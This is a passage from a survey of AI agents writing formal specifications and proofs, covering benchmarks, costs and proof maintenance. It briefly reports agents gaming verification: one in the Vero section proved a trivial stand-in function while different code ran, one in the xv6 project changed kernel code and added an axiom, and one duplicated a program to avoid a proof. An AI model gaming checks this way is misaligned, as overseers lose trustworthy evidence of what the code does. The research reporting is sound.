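The abstract's gains of 50% and 26% over fine-tuning are relative. The number of verified programs rose from 26 to 39 out of 232, and strength, the share of wrong outputs rejected, rose by less than six percentage points. The lead of six verified programs over the Re:Form-style reward could be luck. The gain in strength is more convincing because it appeared at all four model sizes tested. The strength figures are higher than the verified rates, so they must include specifications that failed verification and don't measure the quality of the proved ones.

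Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model with parts of the reward removed. Without the strength reward, the share of wrong outputs rejected per attempt fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the verification reward, the share rose to 29.4%, but the model verified fewer programs than it had before reinforcement learning. That model had learned to write specifications that reject many outputs, whether or not the program meets them.

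Stronger specifications may also help with verification. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's specification, not its code. If that specification is weak, a correct caller may not verify.

This method gets its "correct" outputs by running the program, so if the program has a bug, the strongest specification describes the bug. The method suits rewrites, but it can't show whether new code does what people wanted.

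### Specifications written from a description

For new code, the specification has to come from a description in English. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and asked them to write preconditions and postconditions in Verus. They extended a Verus feature so that specifications could run as ordinary code, then tested each specification on an average of 234 cases. Many cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's solutions. A successful hack supplies a valid input and a wrong output, and the specification has to reject that pair.

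With $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because they made many syntax errors. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the team had checked only that specifications accept what they should, which means many of its specifications were too weak.

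Writing a program was often easier for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing a specification for the same problem. Of 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, it had solved 153 in Python. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on writing specifications as Python functions. The highest success rates were 47.0% on 2,494 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and 20.2% on issues from real projects in SWE-bench Verified. On LeetCode, the specifications were more often too weak than too strict. GPT-5-mini's accepted every valid case for 82.0% of problems but rejected every invalid case for only 59.7%. On the real projects, they were more often too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejected every invalid case for 57.2% of issues but accepted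 every valid case for only 37.4%. Some specifications followed one implementation too closely, and others failed because the model misunderstood how the project's files depend on each other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct specification for 21.0% of these issues in one comparison, while its developer reports that it fixes 77.2% of them. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the real gap may be smaller. Flawed specifications were still somewhat useful. When Qwen3-32B wrote ten solutions to each LeetCode problem and used its own specification to choose one, the share of correct choices rose from 71.2% to 73.9%.

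*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, examines how often a specification that passes the verifier is also right. It covers 7,081 results that Verus had accepted, in which older models had written the specification and proof for an existing Rust function. Only 42.3% passed three further checks: one for empty specifications, one on sample inputs and outputs, and one against a reference specification. The others aren't all wrong. For more than half of them, the only evidence of an error was that Verus couldn't prove a match with the reference.

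One accepted specification was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allowed [9].

Wang and colleagues also altered good specifications to test which errors their samples could detect. The samples caught 391 of 394 preconditions that were too strong and 334 of 415 postconditions that were too weak, but none of the 72 postconditions that were too strong. Each sample of correct behaviour came from a single reference program, so a specification that allows only that program's choices passes. For example, if the reference program always returned the first match, a specification requiring the first match would pass even if users would accept any match.

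Reference specifications also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the 61 references that looked most suspicious and found probable defects in 36. *AuXSpec* (2026) confirmed errors in 22 of 300 reference problems and compared human review with attempted proofs on 14 problems that had specification errors. Only review caught nine of the errors, and those nine problems already had proofs of the wrong statement. Only proof attempts caught two, and both methods caught the other three.

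### What it costs people to write one

Specifying a program can take a person hours, even when the program is simple. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) reports that its first two authors, both computer scientists, spent about 220 hours specifying 50 problems from MBPP, which an introductory Python programmer should be able to solve. That is roughly four and a half hours per problem.

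The time covers more than specifications, though. The two researchers translated each Python solution into Dafny, wrote the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and kept rewriting until the program verified. Agents can now do much of the translation and proof work, so the figure probably overstates the time needed to specify a program today. But it excludes deciding what a program should do, because the problems came with clear descriptions and working solutions.

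Even with that effort, some of the programs contained mistakes. An earlier team had judged five of the 50 specifications wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. They could repair only eight of the 14.

Misu and colleagues also show the risk of leaving the specification unchecked. Given a plain request, GPT-4 produced Dafny code that verified for 104 of 178 problems, but 48 of those programs had no postcondition.

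### Is a specification easier to review than code?

If agents write the specifications, people still have to decide whether those specifications are right. Kleppmann's plan to stop reading AI-written code saves effort only if reading the specification is easier or more reliable than reading the code.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) is the study closest to this question. After a larger quantitative test, it had ten people think aloud while judging whether postconditions matched their functions, with five functions each. In 17 of the 50 cases, participants read the code first or moved back and forth between the code and its documentation. Verified software is meant to spare reviewers from reading the code, so they may lose an aid that people naturally use.

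How a specification is written also affects how well people understand it. In *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023), participants read a precondition and decided which of three inputs it allowed. Those given preconditions from the paper's method were right 88.8% of the time, against 79.7% for the comparison group, and they were faster. The study tested whether people understand a precondition, which is easier than noticing that something is missing from it.

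In *SpecSyn* (2026), students rated specifications for 14 C functions and scored those from the two best automatic systems about as highly as the reference specifications. But the studies of reference specifications suggest that a specification can look good and still be wrong.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that is especially suited to programs that manage memory by hand. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, had to complete the specifications and proofs for 303 functions and succeeded in 31.4% of attempts. At least two researchers then independently judged whether each result kept the intended behaviour.

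The researchers agreed much more about code than about specifications. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for the code and 0.38 for the preconditions and postconditions. Specifications were harder to judge because they had four possible labels, while code was either changed or unchanged. Many of the disagreements arose when the original requirement was in English, as it usually is for a reviewer.

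A fair experiment would ask one group of programmers to find mistakes in programs, such as a sort that drops repeated numbers, and another group to find the same mistakes in specifications that permit them. Researchers would compare how many mistakes each group found and how long it took. A third group could receive the specifications along with a few surprising outputs that each one accepts. For the first sorting specification, those outputs would include the empty list, and a reviewer would hardly need to read logic to see the problem.

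### Specifications for part of the behaviour

Very few projects have any formal specification to review. *Contracts in Practice* (2012) treats this as well known and studies projects that do have one, across more than 260 million lines of code and specification. Dodds argues that most software could not have a complete specification. Even if that is true, it can have a partial one that covers only some properties, such as never crashing.

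The main example in Fan and colleagues' study is of this kind. It is a C function that adds a value to the end of a linked list, a chain of records in which each one points to the next. The precondition requires a list without loops, and the postcondition requires that the result also be a list without loops. Together with VeriFast's built-in rules, these conditions rule out reading memory the function doesn't own, following a null pointer and losing track of memory. But a function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy them, since they don't require the new value to be in the list.

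Such guarantees are useful on their own. Engineers have used VeriFast to prove that two smart-card programs, a Linux device driver and a network component are free of errors such as illegal memory access and division by zero. The rules are the same for every program, so experts can write and check them once. Each program still needs its own proof, which in the linked-list example takes 34 lines of hints and definitions for 16 lines of code.

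A rule against data leaks is harder to state. One common form requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can see. If two inputs x and x' differ only in their secret parts, the program P must give the same public output:

public(x) = public(x') ⇒ public(P(x)) = public(P(x'))

This rule would reject a correct login page, because whether a password works depends on the stored password, which is secret. The specification therefore needs an exception for the login result alone, and someone has to decide how much the exception may reveal. A memory-safety rule rarely needs such decisions, so it is a better place to start.

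Strength scores are a poor guide to how useful a partial specification is. "Never crashes" rejects none of the five wrong outputs in the sorting example, so SpecRL would give it a very low reward. Yet for a program that reads untrusted files, the absence of crashes may be the most important property to prove, and tests can cover the program's other behavior.

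## Do proofs scale to whole repositories and survive change?

A proof about one function covers a small part of a large program, and a team has to keep its proofs working as the program changes. The seL4 kernel is the usual example of how much work this takes. Jane Street puts the effort at 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line. At 23 lines of proof per line of code, the proof is about 200,000 lines long. Few projects could put in that much work, so whether proof can become a normal check depends on how much of it agents can take over.

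### Single functions

Early benchmarks such as DafnyBench and Verina used small programs. The 2025 vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and is the source of the success rates that Tan and Tegmark cite.

Scores on DafnyBench and *Verina* are now close to the maximum. In January, *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) reported 86% on DafnyBench with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model by then. Its system removed unnecessary invariants and suggested standard proof strategies, which added 16 points to the model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 has since reached about 95% on a held-out part of DafnyBench, and the best systems solve more than nine in ten *Verina* tasks.

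### Forty-three repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) moved the test from functions to whole projects. Its benchmark has 43 Lean repositories, 13 translated from verified projects in Dafny, Verus and Rocq and 30 from Python libraries, including ones for IP addresses and text wrapping. The repositories contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 specifications per repository. A typical specification in the paper's small bank example requires a new account to have a balance of zero.

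The benchmark has two modes. In proof-only mode, the agent receives a working implementation and has to prove that it meets every specification. In code-and-proof mode, the agent also writes the functions. The agent has 90 minutes per repository, and a repository counts as finished only when Lean accepts a proof of every specification.

| Agent | Specifications proved, code and proof | Repositories finished, code and proof | Specifications proved, proof only | Repositories finished, proof only |
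|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 87% | 27 | 86% | 25 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 65% | 2 | 60% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 8 | 73% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 2 | 46% | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code, but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories. Ten repositories were not finished by any agent in either mode. The weaker agents finished no repository that GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort did not finish.

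The time limit explains some of this. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, and they had not attempted most of their remaining specifications. An earlier round of the evaluation left seven of 79 specifications unproved for a blockchain deposit contract, but GPT-5.5 proved all 79 in the published round. A team with a real project could let the agent run for days, so these models could probably finish more than 27.

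### From a rate per specification to a rate per repository

Suppose an agent proves each specification with probability p, and success on one has no bearing on success on another. It then finishes a repository with n specifications with probability

p^n

With p = 0.873, the agent would finish a repository with nine specifications, the smallest in the benchmark, 29% of the time. The chance falls to about 7% with 20 specifications and about 0.02% with 63, the average. Adding up the chances for all 43 repositories at their actual sizes gives an expected total of less than one finished repository.

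GPT-5.5 finished 27 repositories, so the assumption that specifications fail independently is badly wrong here. Its 343 unproved specifications all fell in 16 repositories, and four of those contained 224. Failures cluster because the specifications in a repository depend on the same definitions and often on the same missing fact. The grading adds to the clustering, since a repository that doesn't compile can lose credit for all its specifications.

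The formula still shows why the two rates can move so differently. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from medium to extra-high increased the share of specifications proved in code-and-proof mode from 65% to 87%, and the number of finished repositories from 2 to 27. The total cost roughly tripled, but the cost per finished repository fell from about $464 to $106. The team had to estimate more than half of the spending.

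### Why repositories stay unfinished

In a large project, many specifications depend on the same facts, which an agent can prove once as helper lemmas and reuse. In the 82 runs that finished a repository, helpers made up more than 70% of the typical proof, and in 80 of those runs at least one helper served two or more specifications. These figures cover only successful runs, so they don't show that a lack of shared lemmas caused the failures.

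The length of the lemma chains is better evidence. Ye and colleagues counted how many layers of helper lemmas each specification needed in GPT-5.5's successful proofs, then checked how often the other seven runs proved the same specifications. In code-and-proof mode, those runs proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 50.6% of those that needed four or more layers. To prove one of the latter, an agent that starts from the specification has to work out several intermediate facts first.

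Sometimes the missing fact is an invariant. One repository models a piggy bank as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. All eight runs proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications. Each of those 17 concerns a single call. One, for example, states that only the owner can smash the bank. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach. One of them requires the balance recorded in the contract to match the money it holds. To prove this, an agent needs an invariant that is true at the start and stays true after every possible transaction, much as a loop invariant stays true after every pass through a loop. No agent completed such a proof.

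One specification of the deposit contract requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one at a time. Induction on the batch size fails at first because each step depends on the contract still being in a valid state, which the induction hypothesis doesn't guarantee. GPT-5.5 instead proved the stronger statement that after any number of deposits, the state is valid, the list of deposits is correct, and three other settings are unchanged. This is easier to prove because each step can use all five facts from the previous step. The full proof of the contract took about 6,000 lines, with 99 helper lemmas.

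Agents also settle on an implementation early and rarely revise it. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort reached its final median of 65 lines of code within 30 minutes, and after that only the proofs grew. In a polynomial library, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function and then needed to prove that it always agreed with the reference version. It returned to that lemma in 16 scratch files, although replacing its function with a copy of the reference would have made the lemma trivial.

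Letting agents choose the code helped when they chose code that was easier to prove correct. One repository solves the assignment problem, which is to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses a well-known but intricate method, and no agent proved more than 12 of the 19 specifications about it. When they could write the code themselves, three of the four agents wrote programs that try every possible matching, and all three proved all 19. With 20 workers, such a program would try about 2.4 quintillion matchings, but the specifications didn't limit running time, so the repository still counted as finished. Similarly, GPT-5.5 replaced a fast binary search with a slow scan in a library for sorted lists and raised its score there from 24 to 49 of 49.

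Writing the code also created new ways to fail. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications about Huffman coding, a compression method, when it had the reference code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, the project didn't compile, and the model scored zero.

Some of the remaining failures come from strict grading. On a library for Base58, a way of writing data as text, 28 of GPT-5.5's 53 proofs failed because the model used a command that checks cases with Lean's compiler instead of its kernel. The claims were true, but the benchmark accepts only proofs that rely on Lean's three standard axioms. The benchmark needs strict rules like this one. During development, an agent defined a shortest-path function as whatever answer the specification asked for, which made the proof trivial, and attached a separate, real algorithm for the compiled program to run. The output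 matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so tests would have passed, but the proof wasn't about the code that ran. The grader now rejects the construct that made this possible.

### Proving that a specification is impossible

A benchmark with 2,705 specifications will contain some wrong ones, and an honest agent will fail on them. *Vero* includes an audit that lets the agent prove the fault. This works because each specification S is written as a statement about an arbitrary implementation I, so Lean can express the claim that no implementation satisfies it:

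¬∃I S(I)

An agent can also prove that two specifications contradict each other even though each can be satisfied alone. In proof-only mode, it can prove that the reference code violates a specification.

One pair of specifications was for a function that decodes characters in Base64, another text format for data. The first required the function to treat the character "=" as padding. The second required it to reject every character in certain ranges of codes, one of which included "=". GPT-5.5 proved that no function could do both, and the curators excluded "=" from the range. Neither type-checking nor human review had caught the mistake.

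The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 repositories. Eighteen came from mistakes in translation, and 17 lacked a necessary condition, such as two lists having the same length. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before running the evaluation. People had to judge each repair, and one proposed repair was wrong. The audit also can't detect a specification that is too weak, because there is nothing in it to refute.

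### Proofs for systems that already exist

In other repository-level studies, the code and specifications are fixed and the agent only writes proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions and lemmas from eight Rust systems that experts had verified in Verus, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task is a single file that has the proof removed and includes everything the task depends on. Claude Opus 4.5, running in an ordinary coding agent, proved 94% of the tasks. The tasks fall into nine groups by project, and only three groups had every task proved.

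The experts had already split the hard proofs into lemmas, and the standard tasks include the statements of those lemmas. The team also made a version without the statements for the 460 tasks that use them. On these, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and the cost per task rose to $52, from an average of about $14 on the standard set. The hardest project was a controller for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of the project's standard tasks but only 41% of those without the lemma statements, at $96 each. Deciding how to divide the proofs was evidently a large part of the experts' work.

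Putting each task in one file also means the agent doesn't have to search the project. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in the original projects instead. It proved three tasks from a key-value store at 2.2 times the single-file cost. It proved one of two tasks from the operating system and used up its token quota on the other after an hour and more than $40.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this search matters, using 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean projects. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 41.0% when its prompt included exactly the definitions and lemmas that the known proof uses, and 34.8% when the prompt included as much of the whole project as would fit. The first kind of prompt isn't available in practice because it comes from a finished proof. Success rates were also lower for proofs that depended on longer chains of the project's own definitions.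 Tan's scaffold had the same trouble with existing lemmas on Dalek-Bench.

These rates are far below those for the Rust systems, but the two studies differ in language and method. Models in *VeriSoftBench* had eight attempts with up to three repairs each, and couldn't explore the project as an agent would. A coding agent with the right tools can do much better on existing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, in a harness with no special proof strategy, proved every lemma it targeted in four bodies of verified software. The lemmas included 217 from RustBelt, which proves that several of Rust's standard types for sharing data are safe. Those proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen some in training. Experts had also already worked out which lemmas to prove.

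A team can also verify only the code that changes instead of the whole repository. In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues do this with axioms about the existing functions that the new code calls. A tool tests each axiom by running the real function on many inputs, and rejects the axiom if any input violates it. The verifier checks that the axiom is strong enough to complete the proof. This enlarges the trusted base, because the axioms are tested but not proved. An axiom may also become false when someone edits the function, so a team would have to repeat the check after each such edit.

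### Concurrency and a kernel in 102 days

*Vero* has no concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and can interfere with each other. *VeruSAGE-Bench* leaves out the Verus features that experts use for the hardest concurrent programs. Concurrency bugs are a strong reason to want proofs, because they may appear only under timings that tests seldom produce.

*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from four verified Rust projects. In 75 tasks, the agent has to fill a single gap where one proof or a few short ones were removed. In another 17, all the selected proofs in a whole module were removed. Four coding agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 75% to 85% of the single gaps but only 29% to 47% of the modules. A module has a little over four gaps on average. If an agent repaired each gap independently 80% of the time, it would complete a module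 with four gaps 41% of the time, which is within the observed range. But the agents had 20 minutes for every task, including whole modules, so they may also have run out of time.

The largest result on concurrent code comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). Many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment. It applies to the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Among other things, the main theorem states that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted errors. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

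Even if both researchers worked full time throughout, the xv6 project took little more than half a person-year, compared with 25 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things, and the later one could build on newer research and tools. The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 240 for each line of the kernel, which is ten times seL4's ratio. Rocq checks the proof, so people don't have to read it. But slow checking delays every later change, so the researchers constantly monitored how long it took.

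The agents did not plan this proof, and the researchers' prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. The researchers report that the agents were poor at inventing abstractions. For example, the agents described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable until the researchers made them define files and directories. The agents were also poor at setting up the rules for concurrent code, such as which function may use which piece of shared memory at a given moment. Once a function had a clear specification, the agents proved it well. In one case an agent couldn't complete a proof because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom.

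The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one process's secrets can't leak to another. Still, the project and the lemma experiments on the Rust systems suggest that agents can already do most of the work of a large proof if experts provide the structure.

### When the prover or the code changes

A proof can stop working even if the program hasn't changed. Automatic provers search for proofs using rules of thumb, and a new version may not find a proof that the old version found. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, gives an example from AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK language and its verifier, GNATprove. Seven years earlier, he had proved a set of routines that copy memory securely. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. He expected the repair to take him several days and had put it off for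 years.

He gave an agent the code, the tools and his original blog post about the proof. With a few high-level hints, it repaired everything in about an hour, most of which it spent running the prover. He then asked it to make the proofs easier to check, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120.

This is one success, reported by a company that sells the tools, in a nearly ideal case. The program and its specification were known to be correct, and the old annotations already explained why. People also neglect this task because it is tedious, so an agent that does it well removes an obstacle.

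Changes to the code are harder to study, because the proof may have to change with them. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, began with changes that don't affect behaviour. They rewrote programs from *Verina* in 458 ways, proved in Lean that each new version always gives the same result as the old one, and then checked whether the original proof still worked. When they moved a function's body, or one of its branches, into a new helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written reference proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs from three specialized models. The reference proofs usually begin by replacing the function's name with its definition, which after the change contains only a call to the helper.

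Most of these breaks were easy to fix. A standard edit to one name repaired 51 of 54 eligible reference proofs and 58 of 85 proofs by the models. The share of proofs that survive a change is therefore a poor measure of how much work upkeep takes. The programs were also very short, with a median length of one line among those with reference proofs.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) comes closest to a benchmark of maintenance. Agents wrote 12 updates to six verified Python components, and GPT-6 Astra then had up to three responses to prove each updated version. The researchers ran every update twice, once with the old proof and once without it.

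| | With the old proof | From the specification alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proved on the first response | 12 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Proved within three responses | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

An old proof seems to save time, but all of the difference in the second row came from updates to one component. The old functions were only 5 to 17 lines long, and a recent model failed ten of the 24 trials even with the old proof. More attempts might have helped.

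Repairing a proof can also change what it proves without anyone noticing. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes work on a verified garbage collector, the part of a language that frees unused memory. One correction to the meaning of the specification would have looked like routine maintenance to someone who saw only the statistics of the code changes. People had to decide on changes that would have altered the verified result. Spiwack recommends keeping the important theorem statements separate from the long proofs so that any edit to the statements is easy to notice. He once found that his agent had duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct.

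Long proofs are also harder for people to maintain. When Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Rust systems, it added a median of 24 lines of proof where the experts had added nine, and many of the extra lines were unnecessary. Spiwack ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he couldn't follow, so he could neither speed it up nor tell whether the agent was lost. If a function costs $50 to prove and somebody edits it every month, the proof could cost hundreds of dollars a year unless most edits need only small repairs.

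None of these tests replays the history of a real verified project, though doing so would be straightforward. For each past change to a project such as the verified key-value store, researchers would give an agent the old proof and the new code, then record the cost of restoring the proof and whether any theorem had changed. They would also run the same changes through the project's tests, since tests need upkeep too. If most repairs cost a few dollars, proofs would be practical for code that changes every week. If the typical repair cost as much as a new proof, proofs would suit only stable components such as kernels and cryptographic libraries.

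## Do proofs give better software than tests for the same effort?

Even if agents learn to repair proofs with little effort, a team still has to decide whether to put its money and attention into proofs or tests. Two 2026 projects seem to disagree. In one, agents whose prompt named a formal tool wrote no better code than agents whose prompt did not. In the other, agents wrote a large collection of security software and proved it free of run-time errors, apparently with far less supervision than such work normally takes. Neither project compared proofs with tests for the same effort.

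### Naming a tool in the prompt

In September 2026 Dan Luu, who had earlier described the chip company that relied on its tests, published an experiment on instructions of this kind. Each agent had to implement Zstandard (Zstd), a compression format, in Rust from the format's standard. Luu tested 26 versions of the prompt, which differed in one added instruction. Nine versions named a formal tool, such as Verus, Lean or the Rust model checker Kani. Most of the others named a testing technique or library. One added nothing, and one, included as a joke, told the agent to make no mistakes. Four further versions supplied a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can load when it seems relevant.

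Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol 80 times for each version at each of two effort settings, about 4,800 runs in total. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

No version did much better than the rest, and adding nothing scored above average. Seven of the nine formal tools scored below it, and Verus came last. Kani and ACL2 scored slightly above it, but so did the joke, which didn't noticeably change what the agents did. If about half the runs pass, comparing two versions with 160 runs each reliably detects only differences of about 16 points or more, so much of the ranking is probably noise. Luu also warns against reading much into the ranking.

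The logs are more informative than the scores. They show that agents mostly wrote ordinary unit tests and added a little formal work, usually on something unlikely to go wrong.

| Tool named | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
| Verus | Proved simple facts about abstract arithmetic instead of checking their Rust code |
| Lean | Proved arithmetic facts that had little to do with the error-prone parts |
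| Alloy | Modelled parts of the format; one model had an overflow that the real code could not have |
| TLA+ | Built a model in 159 of 160 runs; Luu found no case in which it led to a change in the Rust code |
| Kani | Sometimes checked the real code; one of 160 runs found a non-trivial bug this way |

Some of the proofs established nothing. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a given limit, then concluded the same thing.

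Agents with an SMT solver proved properties related to one of the format's formulas but still implemented the formula incorrectly. The formula adds 32,512 (7F00 in hexadecimal) to a two-byte number, and many agents used a bitwise "or" instead of addition. If the two-byte number is 256, the correct result is 32,768, but the "or" gives 32,512 because 32,512 already contains the bit for 256.

Agents also used property-based testing poorly. In 63 of 160 runs with QuickCheck, a property-based testing library, they checked only one property. They also fed the decompressor random bytes, which mostly test the code that rejects invalid files. When told to fuzz (run the program on large numbers of generated inputs), agents generated inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs, but half of those runs found real bugs.

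Another common mistake was forgetting that Zstd reads some of its data backwards. Agents could identify this risk, but some tested for it with palindromes, which read the same in both directions, so faulty code passed. Anthropic similarly says of hand-written tests that a developer who doesn't think to test an edge case has probably not considered it in the code either.

Longer instructions were not necessarily better. The official skill for Hegel, another property-based testing library, takes up more than 20,000 tokens. It raised costs by 26% at the lower effort setting and 41% at the higher one without making the code more correct. A skill of only a few lines, which Luu wrote in about two minutes, scored best. It told agents to list likely mistakes in the risky parts first and to choose inputs for which a mistaken program and a correct one would behave differently. Luu doesn't consider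 this skill ready for use either.

These were single prompts with no follow-up. In Luu's experience, agents test much better after a person looks at their work and adds a few sentences of direction.

### Property-based tests with more direction

Agents can do much better than this when the prompt also tells them what counts as finished. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 real Python libraries and asked agents to expose them using only the documentation. Given a general request for a failing test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs, usually stopping after the first one. When the prompt required Hypothesis and described the kinds of property to look for, it found 81.2%.

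A shorter prompt, which only told the model to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, raised the figure to 80.8%, so most of that gain didn't come from teaching the model how to test. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two instructions, but the model's habit of stopping early suggests that most of the improvement came from telling it to cover the whole specification. Weaker models benefited less consistently, and two of the eight models in the main comparison found fewer bugs with the detailed prompt than with the general one.

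The benchmark favours property-based testing because its designers chose bugs that the method can expose. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead tested ten widely used programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the GCC compiler. Their main tool is a 290-line prompt that directs an agent to find documented properties, write tests, run them and examine each failure. With Claude Opus 5, it led to 180 bug reports. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 65 bugs that nobody else had reported, fixed 23 of them and rejected three reports. Another 44 reports duplicated bugs that others had found independently.

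Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, exceptions or hangs. In the others the program returned a wrong result, which a test can detect only if it specifies the correct one. In the database ArangoDB, for example, the function that replaces text in a string returned null when the string was empty. The agent's test found this bug by comparing the function with Python's version.

These tests needed no loop invariants and cost about $2.20 to write for each feature tested. They did create work for people, because only nine of 30 distinct test failures sampled were real bugs. The tests also complemented older tools. On GCC and Clang, two specialized fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, and the agent's tests found 4 that neither fuzzer found.

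### Proof as a gate

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the best case so far for proofs by agents. At the German security company secunet, Philipp directed coding agents that wrote security software in SPARK, the subset of Ada that GNATprove can verify. The software includes encryption routines, several schemes designed to resist quantum computers, the network protocols TLS and SSH, and a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. It has 77,700 lines of code, including a 1,800-line hash map that a person wrote. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations.

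The agent worked in a loop:

1. It wrote tests, then a specification, then the code with its proof annotations.
2. It compiled the code, ran the tests and ran GNATprove.
3. It classified each failed obligation, for example as a real bug, a weak loop invariant or a limitation of the prover.
4. It tried cheap repairs first, such as a narrower type for a variable, before it gave the solvers more time.

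A skill file contained rules and worked examples for SPARK, and the agent updated it after each project. Philipp gave high-level direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The agents also checked their code against published test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs) and against independent programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH.

For most of the collection, "proved" means only that the code has no run-time errors, such as numerical overflow, access outside an array or use of a variable before it has a value. GNATprove showed that the hash functions, the AES cipher, one key-exchange routine and a few other components compute what their specifications require. It did not show this for any of the quantum-resistant schemes or any complete protocol.

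### How much supervision the agents saved

Philipp estimates that supervising this took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from one module, FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a similar implementation and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which is 40 times less. Including the time for review and for building the skill file lowers the ratio to about 20, which implies roughly 12 hours in total.

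The ratio comes from one junior developer and one module, which is very little evidence, and Philipp himself calls the comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks. Philipp also reports hours for two more modules, which brings the total to about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees, but he has no human development times to compare them with. For the rest of the collection, he says only that the effort per module was comparable.

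Other estimates vary widely. According to the June talk by Lean, a researcher took 27 working days with Claude to verify part of the smart-contract language Move, and estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, or four to five times as long. A year earlier, in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert had Claude Code formalize one of his old papers and thought this had probably taken longer than doing it by hand. The tools improved a lot in between, but both estimates depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

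All three estimates compare proofs by agents with proofs by people. Even if the factor of 40 is right, it shows that proofs now take less effort, not that they are a better use of effort than tests.

### Three failures at secunet

Two of the defects that Philipp describes remained after proof. In FrodoKEM, the routine that encodes a message always put two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. GNATprove had proved that the routine had no run-time errors, and the routine passed the test vectors for the smallest version. The vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

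Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The specification was perhaps missing rather than wrong, because the proof covered only run-time errors and nothing required the routine to compute the right encoding.

The other defect was in SSH, which protects remote logins. The two sides of a connection derive their encryption keys by hashing four values joined in a fixed order: a shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, a letter identifying the key, and a session identifier. The agent put two of them in the wrong order.

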